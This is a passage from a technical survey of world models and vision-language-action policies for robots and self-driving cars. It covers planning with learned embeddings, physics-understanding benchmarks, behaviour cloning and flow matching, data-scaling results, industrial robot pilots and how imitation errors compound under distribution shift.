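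In simulated kitchens, models gained abilities in a fairly sensible order as training computation grew. They could move the gripper to a position after about $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, and do so while holding an object after about $3 \times 10^{20}$. They learned to get round an obstacle between $10^{21}$ and $10^{22}$ operations, and to push an object towards a target at about $10^{22}$. On the obstacle task, smaller models at first often beat larger ones. The trend became regular only after the researchers used ten-step predictions instead of two-step ones at the end of training, so low error on short predictions is a poor guide to how well a model plans over a long horizon.

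On a real arm, with a single goal picture, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place trials. The pick-and-place figure isn't comparable with V-JEPA 2-AC's, because RoboJEPA had no intermediate pictures. As a reference, the researchers ran $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model that takes written instructions. It succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place trials but only 5% of grasps and no lifts, perhaps because the word "lift" is rare in the DROID data used to fine-tune it. RoboJEPA's planner avoids that problem because it only needs a picture, but someone has to produce the picture first. The planner also takes several seconds on several processors, which is too slow to catch a falling object.

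### Generating the future as video

A world model can also predict the camera picture itself. Assran and colleagues compared the two approaches by fine-tuning an early version of Cosmos, NVIDIA's video generator, on the same robot data and using it for planning in one of the laboratories. Cosmos reached a position in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object, while V-JEPA 2-AC did so in 80% of trials with cups and 50% of trials with boxes.

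Much of the difference may come from speed. On the same graphics processor, Cosmos took four minutes to plan each action and tested 800 candidates, or 0.3 seconds per candidate. V-JEPA 2-AC tested 8,000 candidates in 16 seconds, or 0.002 seconds per candidate. The comparison is therefore good evidence that embeddings make planning faster, but weaker evidence of which model predicts better. Assran and colleagues also believed they were the first to try controlling a robot with Cosmos, so its settings had not been tuned over years of use.

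NVIDIA has since moved towards handling many kinds of data with a single model. *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a family of models that take in and produce language, pictures, video, sound and actions. One part of the network generates step by step, as a language model does, and another produces pictures and sound by diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it. NVIDIA recommends using the models to produce synthetic training data, to serve as a starting point for specialised models, and to simulate environments for training robots. These uses need pictures that other software can process as if a camera had taken them.

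Driving companies build world models for similar reasons. GAIA-1, which the British company Wayve introduced in 2023, generates street video from earlier video, written descriptions and the car's speed and steering, so a developer can request a wet road or a sudden swerve. Waymo's world model, announced in 2026, builds on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose model for generating interactive scenes, and produces lidar data as well as camera images. Both can create dangerous situations that a company could not safely stage and may rarely have recorded. That also means developers often have no recording to check the result against. If generated drivers brake earlier than real ones, for instance, a car's software will perform better in the generated street than on a real one.

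Video generators can also produce a different possible future on each run, while RoboJEPA's predictor gives only one embedding per sequence of actions. That embedding may be a compromise between several futures. Researchers have proposed a JEPA that predicts probabilities instead, but according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), it exists so far only in theory and toy experiments.

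### Forecasting lidar scans without labels

It is useful for a driving system to predict which parts of the road will be occupied in the next few seconds. Nobody has to label these areas by hand, because a later lidar scan shows most of them. If a pulse returns from a solid object 30 metres away, the space along its path was empty up to that object, but the pulse gives no information about what is behind it.

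Khurana and colleagues used this in *Point Cloud Forecasting as a Proxy for 4D Occupancy Forecasting* (2023). Their network divides the space around the car into small cells and predicts the probability $o_i$ that each one will be occupied. For a pulse that passes through cells at distances $d_1, d_2, \dots$, the expected distance at which it stops is

$$\hat{d} = \sum_i d_i\, o_i \prod_{j<i} (1 - o_j)$$

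The product is the probability that the pulse gets past all the earlier cells. Suppose the cells at 10, 20 and 30 metres have probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. The expected distance is 20 × 0.5 + 30 × 0.5 = 25 metres. If the real pulse later returns from 30 metres, the error is 5 metres, and training reduces it by lowering the probability at 20 metres.

Predicting occupancy first helps separate what the model learns about the scene from the details of a particular scanner. A scan depends on the scanner's position and the angles of its pulses, as well as on what is around it, such as a parked van. A model that predicts raw points has to learn about both the scanner and its surroundings, and some of what it learns would be wrong for another scanner. In *UnO* (2024), Agro and colleagues at the driving company Waabi also learned occupancy from unlabelled lidar, but predicted it for any chosen point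 and time instead of for fixed cells.

As with skin temperature, a low average error can be misleading here. Most of a street stands still, so a model can predict most returns by copying the last scan and correcting for the car's movement. A pedestrian about to step off the kerb may account for only a few dozen of 100,000 points. The model also gets no training signal where the scanner's view is blocked, such as behind a bus.

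### Telling possible events from impossible ones

A model that predicts video well might have learned some physics, such as the rule that objects continue to exist when something hides them. Psychologists test babies for this by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look. With models, researchers measure prediction error instead, which they call "surprise". They show the model two videos that differ in one event, one possible and one impossible. The model passes if its error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50% on average.

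*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) reports that the first V-JEPA, which had no physical rules built in, passed such tests on three datasets. It was about 98% accurate on IntPhys, which uses simple computer-generated scenes. These results are evidence against the view that a system needs some innate knowledge of objects to learn intuitive physics.

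Later that year, an overlapping group of Meta researchers made the test harder in *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They built realistic scenes with shadows, textures and moving cameras, and hid objects for longer. Each scene has four videos. For example, a ball rolls down a path and bounces off a brick in one video, and passes straight through the brick in another. The other two show the same movements without the brick, so rolling straight on is possible and bouncing is not. A model therefore can't score well by always having a larger error for one kind of movement.

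| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos (4 billion parameters) | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 (predicts pixels) | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (answers in words) | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not tested | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The models' scores on the main set are slightly inflated, since most are the best of about a dozen runs with different settings. V-JEPA 2 did worse on the older IntPhys test than its predecessor, although it had trained on about ten times as many videos. Models other than JEPAs can also do well on IntPhys. Cosmos did, and it predicts a compressed form of a picture that a decoder can turn back into pixels.

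The sharp drop in performance on IntPhys 2 may come from the models' short input windows rather than from their having learned nothing about solid objects. Many of them process 16 frames at a time. To fit a ball's long disappearance and return into one window, the researchers have to space the frames widely, which makes the movement jerky. Either cause would be a problem for using the models on a street, where a bus can hide a cyclist for several seconds.

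Prediction error may not measure physical surprise at all. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, simulated a ball falling towards either a solid platform or a gap. For each case, they made one video in which the ball stops at the height of the platform and one in which it keeps falling. The ball should stop at the platform and fall through the gap. V-JEPA 2's average error was larger for the stopping video in both cases, which fits the physics only for the gap. The falling ball may be easier to predict only because it continues its movement from the earlier frames.

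The paper is a preprint by three authors at Bulgarian secondary schools, so other groups should repeat the experiment, but its design is simple and the code is public. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) gives an example consistent with its result. In one pair of IntPhys videos, V-JEPA 2 and two other models had larger errors for the possible event than for the impossible one, in the place where the impossible event occurs. The suggested reason is that only the possible video contained a moving object there.

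Clearer violations are easier to detect. *LeWorldModel* reports that the model's error rose in three simulated environments whenever an object suddenly jumped to a random place. But Hristov and colleagues found that colour changes, which break no law of mechanics, also raised this model's error. They also trained linear probes on V-JEPA 2's embeddings of IntPhys 2 videos, which distinguished possible from impossible events 58% of the time. The embeddings seem to contain a little physical information that the prediction error doesn't reliably reflect.

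### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

Videos contain so much that it is hard to say what a model should have learned from them. Planetary orbits are a cleaner case. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses and could predict them very accurately. Isaac Newton then explained them with a force that also applies to falling apples and tides:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

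Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model trained to predict orbits learns something like Newton's law of gravitation, $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$. Here $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions on new solar systems were nearly perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

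The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on a planet, using a small number of correct answers. They reasoned that a physicist who knows Newton's law needs very few examples to work out forces, so a model that had learned the law should too. The forces it predicted were inaccurate. To find out what rule it was following, they used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. In five samples of solar systems, they got five different formulas, all of them nonsense, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, speeds and positions, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

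Part of this test may have been impossible. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, and the simulation left out the pull between planets, so the positions give the model little information about one of the masses in the formula. This could explain errors in the exact size of the forces, but not why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which is easy to calculate from the positions.

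Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such models learn instead. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict the next move and then fine-tuned them to output the whole board. These boards were often wrong, but the wrong ones frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. Training had kept the information needed to predict the next move, which doesn't include the colour of a disc that affects no legal move.

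This kind of test shows what a model falls back on when it has few examples of a new task. It doesn't prove that the network has no representation of the force, or that every predictor would fail in the same way. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from how the model was built. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the model started with no information about which positions were close together. A linear probe on the trained model recovered a bin's position with an $R^2$ of only 0.86, and a model that represents positions poorly can hardly calculate $1/r^2$.

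Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training, which stopped small errors from growing. When their model received the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only the last two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. They call the first model Keplerian and the second Newtonian.

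The second result is less surprising than it sounds. For short time steps, the next position is approximately

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \vec a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

where $\vec a$ is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model that has only two positions and predicts the next one accurately must calculate something very close to the force, because nothing else is missing from the equation. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need no more. They also used a simpler setting, with one planet and a sun of fixed mass. And the Keplerian model made better predictions far ahead, so a developer who chose between the two by their prediction error would have thrown Newton away.

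I take the two papers to be compatible: both models learned whatever made their own prediction task easiest.

### Beyond the training examples

Physical laws are most useful for predicting situations that nobody has recorded. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang and colleagues tested whether video generators can make such predictions, using simulated balls and other shapes that move and collide in two dimensions. Because the simulator follows exact rules, they could choose which speeds and sizes the model saw in training and measure its errors on others. The generated movements were almost perfect within the training range, and more varied data helped with new combinations of familiar objects. Larger models and more data did little to reduce errors outside the training range.

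The mistakes suggest that the models imitated the most similar training example, and that colour mattered more to similarity than size, speed or shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given a blue ball turned it into a blue square. These generators were much smaller than commercial ones and were trained only on simple shapes, so a model trained on millions of hours of real video might do better. But the experiment does show that a model can predict almost perfectly inside its training range without having learned a general rule.

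Large commercial generators are harder to test because outsiders don't know what is in their training data. *Apple-π* (2026) compares such models on scenes that involve gravity, momentum or inertia alone and on scenes that combine them. The models generally did worse on the combined scenes, where the motion produced by one law is the starting point for the next, as when a ball rolls off a table and hits another ball. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, although the same laws apply to both. Written prompts also complicate testing. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple in a generated video may fall because the model learned something about falling, or because the prompt said that it falls.

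The company Archetype AI made the broadest claim for learned physics in *A Phenomenological AI Foundation Model for Physical Signals* (2024). It trained a model called Newton on 0.59 billion measurements from unrelated instruments, including sensors for electric current, fluid flow and light, without building in any physical laws. According to the company, this one model could predict the movement of a weight on a spring, temperatures and the load on an electricity grid, including kinds of process absent from its training data. If each measurement is a single reading, the dataset has only as many readings as about 2,600 hours of BCG-FM's bed-sensor signal.

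No independent group appears to have replicated the result. Springs, daily temperatures and electricity demand also all rise and fall in fairly regular cycles, so a model that is good at continuing curves could predict all three without having learned anything about springs. A better test would follow Vafa and colleagues by fine-tuning the model on a few labelled recordings to output the spring's stiffness, then trying it on much stiffer springs.

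## Turning sensor input into the movements of cars and robots

V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA choose a robot's movements by predicting and comparing the results of many possible movements. Most large models that control robots or cars skip this search and output movements directly from the current sensor readings. These models, called policies, are trained on recordings of people doing similar jobs.

### One control cycle

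Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, describe LingBot-VLA, a vision-language-action model that the company Robbyant built for two-armed robots. Suppose an operator tells such a robot to stack some bowls. One cycle then goes like this:

1. Three cameras, one on the head and one on each wrist, take pictures. The robot also reads the positions of its joints and grippers, which makes 16 numbers for a robot with two seven-joint arms.
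2. Qwen2.5-VL, a model already trained on pictures and text, turns the pictures and the instruction into embeddings.
3. A second network, the action expert, combines these embeddings with the joint positions and outputs a chunk of 50 consecutive actions. At 16 numbers per action, a chunk holds 800 numbers.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, then takes new pictures and starts again.

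An action is typically a target position for each joint, and a conventional controller drives the motors towards it.

Chunks help because large networks are slow. If a robot's arms need 25 commands a second and the network takes 0.2 seconds per run, producing one action per run would supply only five commands a second. A chunk of 50 actions covers two seconds, so the robot can carry out the first second of it while the network prepares the next chunk. But chunks also make the robot slower to react. If a bowl slips just after the cameras take their pictures, the robot may continue its planned movements for another second.

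LingBot-VLA's inputs don't include touch, so it has to infer the state of a grip from camera images and joint positions. Developers can add touch readings as another input vector, which would help when the robot's fingers hide an object from the cameras.

A car follows a similar cycle. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes in front-camera images, a driving instruction and the car's recent path. It outputs waypoints, which are positions the car should reach at set times, and a controller can convert these into steering and braking. The main network has 7 or 8 billion parameters, depending on the version, and is too slow for driving. The researchers therefore added a smaller network of 500 million parameters, called an action expert, which cut the delay by 37%.

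Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model that breaks a job into steps and checks progress, and a vision-language-action model that produces the movements. The successor to Gemini Robotics 2, Gemini Robotics 2.5, appeared in November 2026 and keeps this division. It runs on cloud servers, according to *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* (UA.News), so every exchange with the robot adds a network delay.

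### Copying what people did

The usual way to train a policy is behaviour cloning, which means training it to copy recorded actions. In its simplest form, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

where $o_i$ is everything the sensors recorded at moment $i$, $a_i$ is the action the operator took, and $\pi(o_i)$ is the action the policy outputs. With chunks, $a_i$ is the whole sequence of actions that followed.

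The robot records the operator's actions automatically, so they don't need labeling, but a person still has to perform them. For LingBot-VLA, operators either steered robots remotely with virtual-reality equipment or moved a matching pair of arms that the robot imitated. The full 20,000 hours of recordings would take one person about ten years of full-time work. Annotators then cut the recordings into single actions, and a language model wrote an instruction for each.

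A policy copies the operators' habits along with their skills. For their test tasks, Wu, Lu and colleagues told operators to slow down whenever they touched an object. The researchers recorded 150 demonstrations of each task and kept the best 130.

The loss measures how closely the robot's movements match the operator's, not whether the robot completes the task. A gripper that closes a few millimetres too early has a small error but may drop the cup. Reaching the cup by a different route produces a large error even if the robot then picks it up. Small errors can also move a robot into positions that no demonstration covers.

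### Passing left or passing right

Squared error is a poor choice when there are several good ways to do something. For example, when a bollard stands in the middle of a road, half of the recorded drivers might pass it on the left and half on the right. If the left-hand route is coded as +1, the right-hand route as −1 and driving straight into the bollard as 0, the average of the recorded routes is 0. As with the unpredictable sensor readings discussed earlier, the average has the lowest squared error, so the policy learns to hit the bollard.

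Using the absolute error instead doesn't solve the problem. Every output between −1 and +1 then has the same average error of 1, so the loss doesn't discourage a collision. If 60% of the drivers went left, +1 would have the lowest error and the policy would pass safely, but a developer can't count on a majority in every situation.

One solution is to treat actions as words. The developer converts movements into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model outputs a probability for each token, such as 50% for one that starts a pass on the left and 50% for one that starts a pass on the right. The software picks one, and the model predicts the next token based on that choice, so a path that starts to the left is likely to continue on the left.

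Flow matching keeps the actions continuous. Training starts from a demonstrated action $A$ and random noise $\epsilon$, and mixes them in a proportion $s$ between 0 and 1:

$$A_s = sA + (1-s)\epsilon$$

The network $v$ receives the mixture, the sensor data $o$ and the value of $s$, and learns the direction from the noise to the action:

$$L = \lVert v(A_s, o, s) - (A - \epsilon) \rVert^2$$

To produce a movement, the software starts from random noise and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction the network outputs. Diffusion, which many robot models use, is similar, but the network usually learns to predict the noise to remove.

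This works even though the loss is still a squared error and the network still learns averages, because it averages directions separately for each noisy value. In the bollard example, with a perfectly trained network, noise from a standard bell curve and ten equal steps, a random start at 0.40 first drifts towards the middle, reaching 0.28 after four steps, because the mixtures are still mostly noise and could have come from either route. As the noise shrinks, a positive value becomes much more likely to have come from +1 than from −1, so the average direction turns to the left and the remaining steps take the value to 1.00. A start at −0.40 ends at −1.00 in the same way, so the car passes on the left in about half of the runs and on the right in the rest.

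A robot that chooses a side at random could still switch sides at the next cycle. Chunks reduce this risk because one choice covers a second or two of movement. DriveVLA-W0's action expert also receives the car's previous actions, which helps it continue a manoeuvre the car has already begun.

Li and colleagues compared three versions of their action expert: one that uses flow matching, one that treats actions as tokens, and one trained on absolute error. Flow matching often had an advantage on small driving datasets, but the token version did best on their largest dataset. This is a reason not to assume that flow matching is always better, though it isn't clear how far the result applies elsewhere, because the large dataset is private and comes from one group.

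The same issue affects how developers compare training data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, published in November 2025, reports squared error and reverse KL divergence for models pretrained on eight different datasets. Reverse KL is low if the model's actions lie close to ones a person might take, even if the model doesn't reproduce all of those actions. The two measures rank the datasets differently. One combined dataset gave the worst squared error on practical applications but also the best reverse KL.

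### Starting from pictures and words

Even 20,000 hours of demonstrations cover few of the objects and requests a robot might meet, so developers usually start from a model already trained on other data, most often pictures and text from the web. Such a model connects the words "watering can" with what a watering can looks like. It has learned much less about how hard to squeeze one, because captions rarely include that information.

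Gemini Robotics 2.5 belongs to this family. The July 2026 results for its predecessor, Gemini Robotics 2, are a useful baseline. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* gives success rates for Apollo 2, Apptronik's humanoid robot with five-fingered hands. It succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. It tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts and closed a ziplock bag in 40%. Another robot with two-fingered grippers did better, succeeding in 74% of attempts at general picking and placing and 90% at precise insertion.

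In November, DeepMind reported that version 2.5 had a success rate 30% to 100% higher than earlier versions, depending on the task, and worked 20% to 30% faster. It tested the model on more than 200 tasks, including serving food with tongs and moving liquid with a pipette. If the increases in success rate are relative, a rate that doubled was at most 50% before, and one that rose by 30% was at most 77%, because no rate can exceed 100%. A robot whose success rate doubled from 40% to 80% would still fail one attempt in five.

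Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* also claims "human-level dexterity" but gives no measurements. In July, Parada had said the company was still working towards that level of dexterity.

The best-known result is a 96% success rate in a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) describes how the humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each vehicle needed. Loose metal parts are hard to pick out of a bin because they overlap and can catch on one another. The robot worked on active production lines, a more demanding setting than a laboratory, and according to DeepMind, it corrected gaps in the trays by itself.

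Apptronik's chief executive said the models had improved during a few weeks of additional training before they moved to the factory, so the pilot did not test whether the robot could do a job it had never practised. The robot sorted parts that someone else would fit, although UA.News describes the work as assembly.

Infobae doesn't report what counts as one success, so the 96% is hard to interpret. If 96% of trays were right, a worker has to correct one tray in 25. If the figure refers to single brackets and a tray holds ten, only about 66% of trays would have all their brackets right, assuming independent errors. Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, said that gaining the last 4% would be difficult. Parada said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many tasks.

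The American company Physical Intelligence also builds on models trained on pictures and text. Physical Intelligence (2026) published two customers' accounts of its π0.6 model. Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, reports a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. This is close to the Mercedes-Benz figure but probably measures something else. The other customer, Weave, defines autonomy as a share of total time, and if Ultra does too, people controlled the robot remotely for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Those 17 minutes could be one long stoppage or a hundred ten-second corrections, which would make very different demands on staff.

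Weave's robots fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. When Physical Intelligence included Weave's own recordings in pretraining, the robots needed half as many interventions per load, and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. A general model can evidently still learn a lot from the workplace where it will be used. Both customers sell robots that run on the model, so neither is impartial, but packing real orders is a tougher test than a staged demonstration.

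### Starting from video or from physical work

Developers can also train a model to predict how scenes change. V-JEPA 2-AC was trained this way, so it needed very little robot data. DriveVLA-W0 adds video prediction to a vision-language-action model.

Li and colleagues did this because recorded actions provide so little to learn from. A three-second path of six waypoints is just 12 numbers if each waypoint has two coordinates, while a single picture contains hundreds of thousands. They call this a "supervision deficit", and observed that without further training signals a large driving model can do worse than a small specialised one. Their remedy is to add a second loss:

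$$L = L_{\text{action}} + \alpha L_{\text{image}}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the pictures count. One version of the model predicts each picture as a series of tokens, given earlier pictures and actions. Another uses diffusion to generate the next picture from the network's representation of the current picture and action. Predicting the current picture would be too easy there, because the network has already processed it. The software skips picture generation while the car is driving, so the extra training adds no delay.

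Generalist AI relies more heavily on recordings of physical work. GEN-0's training data includes 270,000 hours of people and machines handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, over 13 times as many hours as LingBot-VLA's. The company collects this data with thousands of recording devices as well as robots, so presumably not every hour shows a robot at work. In 2025 it said it was collecting more than 10,000 new hours a week. These recordings capture details that web pictures lack, such as how a hand slows before contact. GEN-0's dataset is not available to download.

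These three starting points overlap. DriveVLA-W0 begins with a model trained on pictures and text, and Generalist AI writes that GEN-0 builds on the strengths of such models. The companies also use different robots and tasks, so their success rates can't show which starting point is best.

### Does more data produce better movements?

Wu, Lu and colleagues pretrained versions of LingBot-VLA on 3,000 to 20,000 hours of data. They then trained each version further on demonstrations of 25 tasks and measured how often real robots completed them. Both the success rate and the share of steps completed rose with more pretraining data, and the trend was broadly similar on each of three robot types. They saw no sign of a plateau at 20,000 hours.

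They call this the first empirical evidence of favourable scaling in real-world robot learning, although Generalist AI had published results with real robots in November 2025. Their experiment is valuable mainly because it measured completed tasks, not only prediction errors. But larger collections also tend to be more varied, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from extra hours and how much from variety.

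LingBot-VLA still failed in most trials. The researchers compared it with three other models on 100 tabletop tasks, fine-tuning every model on 130 demonstrations per task. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed every step within three minutes. The table gives success rates in per cent, with 15 trials for each task and robot.

| Robot | WALL-OSS | GR00T N1.6 | π0.5 | LingBot-VLA |
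|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agibot G1 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| AgileX | 2.3 | 3.3 | 17.2 | 18.9 |
| Galaxea R1Pro | 6.9 | 14.3 | 14.1 | 21.0 |
| Leju KUAVO 4 Pro | 3.3 | 6.5 | 12.9 | 15.6 |
| Average | 3.9 | 7.3 | 13.0 | 16.9 |

The averages hide large differences between tasks. On the AgileX robot, π0.5 succeeded in 93% of trials on one task and LingBot-VLA in 13%, but on another task π0.5 never succeeded and LingBot-VLA succeeded in 60% of trials. The version of LingBot-VLA in the table had been trained to match the output of a separate depth model, which improved its results on two of the robots and worsened them on the other two. All four models used the same fine-tuning settings, but Robbyant's researchers chose those settings, and another company might get better results from its own model with different ones.

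LingBot-VLA did much better in simulation, where it succeeded in 88.6% of trials on 50 other tasks. Because the tasks differ, the gap doesn't directly measure how misleading simulation is, but anyone who read only the simulated score would expect a much more capable robot.

Generalist AI fitted a scaling law to the error in predicting a person's next action:

$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha}$$

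$D$ is the number of recorded action sequences in pretraining, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ come from fitting the curve. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in DriveVLA-W0's loss.) If $\alpha$ were 0.1, doubling the data would lower the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. Unlike the scaling laws for wearables and for RoboJEPA, this formula has no minimum error. It can't hold indefinitely, because two competent people fold the same shirt differently, and no amount of data will let a model predict exactly which movement comes next. This is a reason to be cautious when the company uses the curve to predict how well a model would handle clothes after pretraining on a billion sequences.

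Network size also mattered. GEN-0 models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving early in training, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. SensorFM's smallest version likewise gained nothing from extra data. Generalist AI describes the change between the smaller and larger GEN-0 models as a "phase transition", but a few model sizes are not enough to show whether the change is sudden or gradual.

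The company also tested GEN-0 on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were rating. More pretraining raised the average success rate even when the models then trained on only 5.6 hours of task data, so pretraining reduces the need for demonstrations of a particular job. Success rates were highest, reaching 99% in some cases, when models had used all the pretraining data and more than 550 hours of task data.

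Some driving models receive a list of cars and pedestrians that other software has already detected and tracked, so a scaling law for those models doesn't show how well learning from raw pictures scales. DriveVLA-W0 takes camera images as input. Li and colleagues trained it on up to 70 million frames from more than a million clips, about 680 times as much data as NAVSIM, a public driving benchmark. They report that extra data helped more when the model also had to predict pictures, and that more recorded actions alone couldn't match this benefit.

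The test set had only 100 difficult situations, and the main measure was the average distance between the planned waypoints and those of the recorded drive. This measure has the same weakness as behaviour cloning, because a car that passes the bollard safely on the other side gets a large error. The researchers also calculated a collision rate, which partly compensates for this. But comparing three-second plans with a recording doesn't show how the car would perform over an hour of driving, when each movement changes what the camera records next.

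### New objects, rooms, tasks and bodies

A robot that can fold an unfamiliar shirt may be unable to fold anything in an unfamiliar room, even though companies often say that their models "generalise".

Some of the best evidence on how robots handle new objects comes from Physical Intelligence's customers. People bring all kinds of clothes to a laundromat, and a warehouse packs thousands of different orders, so the robots must regularly handle items that nobody demonstrated. But neither customer gives a separate success rate for those items. Wu, Lu and colleagues used standard objects and changed only their positions and angles. The Mercedes-Benz pilot involved a limited range of brackets.

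V-JEPA 2-AC's trials with cups and boxes are a clearer test of performance in new rooms, because its robot training data included neither laboratory, though it did include the same type of arm. LingBot-VLA's trials used the same individual robots that had recorded its demonstrations. In simulation, LingBot-VLA's success rate fell only from 88.6% in tidy scenes to 86.7% in scenes with varied lighting, backgrounds and clutter, while π0.5's fell from 82.7% to 76.8%. But the developers had trained both models on 25,000 demonstrations in similarly varied scenes, so the simulation didn't test them on a new kind of variation.

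The evidence is weakest for new tasks. Wu, Lu and colleagues note that about half of the basic actions in their test were not among the 100 most frequent in pretraining, but those actions could still have appeared many times, and the models practised every test task before the trials. Generalist AI used one long task that its models had never trained on, but the published curve measures errors in predicting actions, not whether the models finished the task. RoboJEPA provides more direct evidence because it had only a goal picture and no demonstrations of the task. But it often failed, and its tasks of lifting or moving one object were much simpler than packing an order.

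A new robot body changes the camera images and the effect of each action, since the same joint angles put the gripper in a different place if the arm is longer. Parada reports that a smaller version of Gemini Robotics 2, which runs on the robot itself, can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. She names three such robots, which differ considerably in shape and sensors, but gives no success rates.

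The comparison of LingBot-VLA with its rivals suggests how much a model's success depends on the robot's body. One rival, GR00T N1.6, succeeded in 14.3% of trials on the Galaxea R1Pro but in only 3.3% to 6.5% on the other three robots. Wu, Lu and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of R1Pro data in its pretraining. The gap appeared even though all four robots have two arms with simple grippers and GR00T had trained on 130 demonstrations of each task on each robot.

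## Failures in conditions the training data did not cover

GR00T N1.6 probably did worse on the three robots other than the Galaxea R1Pro because of mild distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in the training data and those in use. A finished product can have the same problem in fog or after someone bumps a camera.

Training lowers a model's average error over all its recordings, so errors in rare situations have little effect on training. Suppose one training picture in 10,000 shows a low sun straight ahead, and a driving model gets half of those pictures wrong. Those mistakes add only 0.005 percentage points to its overall error rate. But on a westbound road on a clear winter evening, nearly every picture shows a low sun ahead, and the error rate approaches 50%.

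Glare and fog remove information from the data. Where the sun saturates a camera sensor, neighbouring pixels all hold the same maximum value, and training cannot enable a model to recover a pedestrian from them. A camera knocked out of alignment still records the scene, but each point in the image now corresponds to a different place in the world. If the camera turns by two degrees, a cup 60 centimetres away appears about 2 centimetres from its true position, which may be enough for a gripper to miss the handle. The same turn makes a cyclist 50 metres ahead of a car appear 1.7 metres to one side, or about half a lane.

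A new type of lidar may send out its pulses at different angles, so the same street produces a different pattern of points. Rare events can cause failures even when the sensors work perfectly. Cameras can clearly record a flooded street or a police officer waving cars through a red light, but few training demonstrations show how to respond to either.

### How small errors grow

A policy's mistakes change what its sensors record next, whereas a model that mislabels a photograph receives the same next photograph either way. If a car drifts 30 centimetres towards the kerb, its cameras record the road from a position that drivers in the training data were seldom in. The policy's next output is then more likely to be wrong, and the car may drift further.

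Even without this feedback, small error rates add up. If a robot gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 500 steps without an error is $0.999^{500}$, or about 61%. At 25 commands a second, 500 steps take only 20 seconds. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the robot never corrects one, so a robot that tries again after a missed grasp will do better.

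Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 how bad the feedback can get. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of a wrong action in situations like those in the demonstrations, let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each wrong action cost 1. In the worst case, the first error takes the policy somewhere so unfamiliar that every later action is wrong too. A first error at step $t$ then costs $T-t+1$, and the expected total is at most

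$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \epsilon T^2$$

Their theorem shows that imitation can add at most $\epsilon T^2$ to the demonstrator's cost. If the policy could recover from every error immediately, it would add only $\epsilon T$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, that is an average of 0.5 wrong actions over 500 steps and 1 over 1,000 steps. In the worst case, the averages are 107 and 368 wrong actions, so doubling the length of the task more than triples the number of wrong actions.

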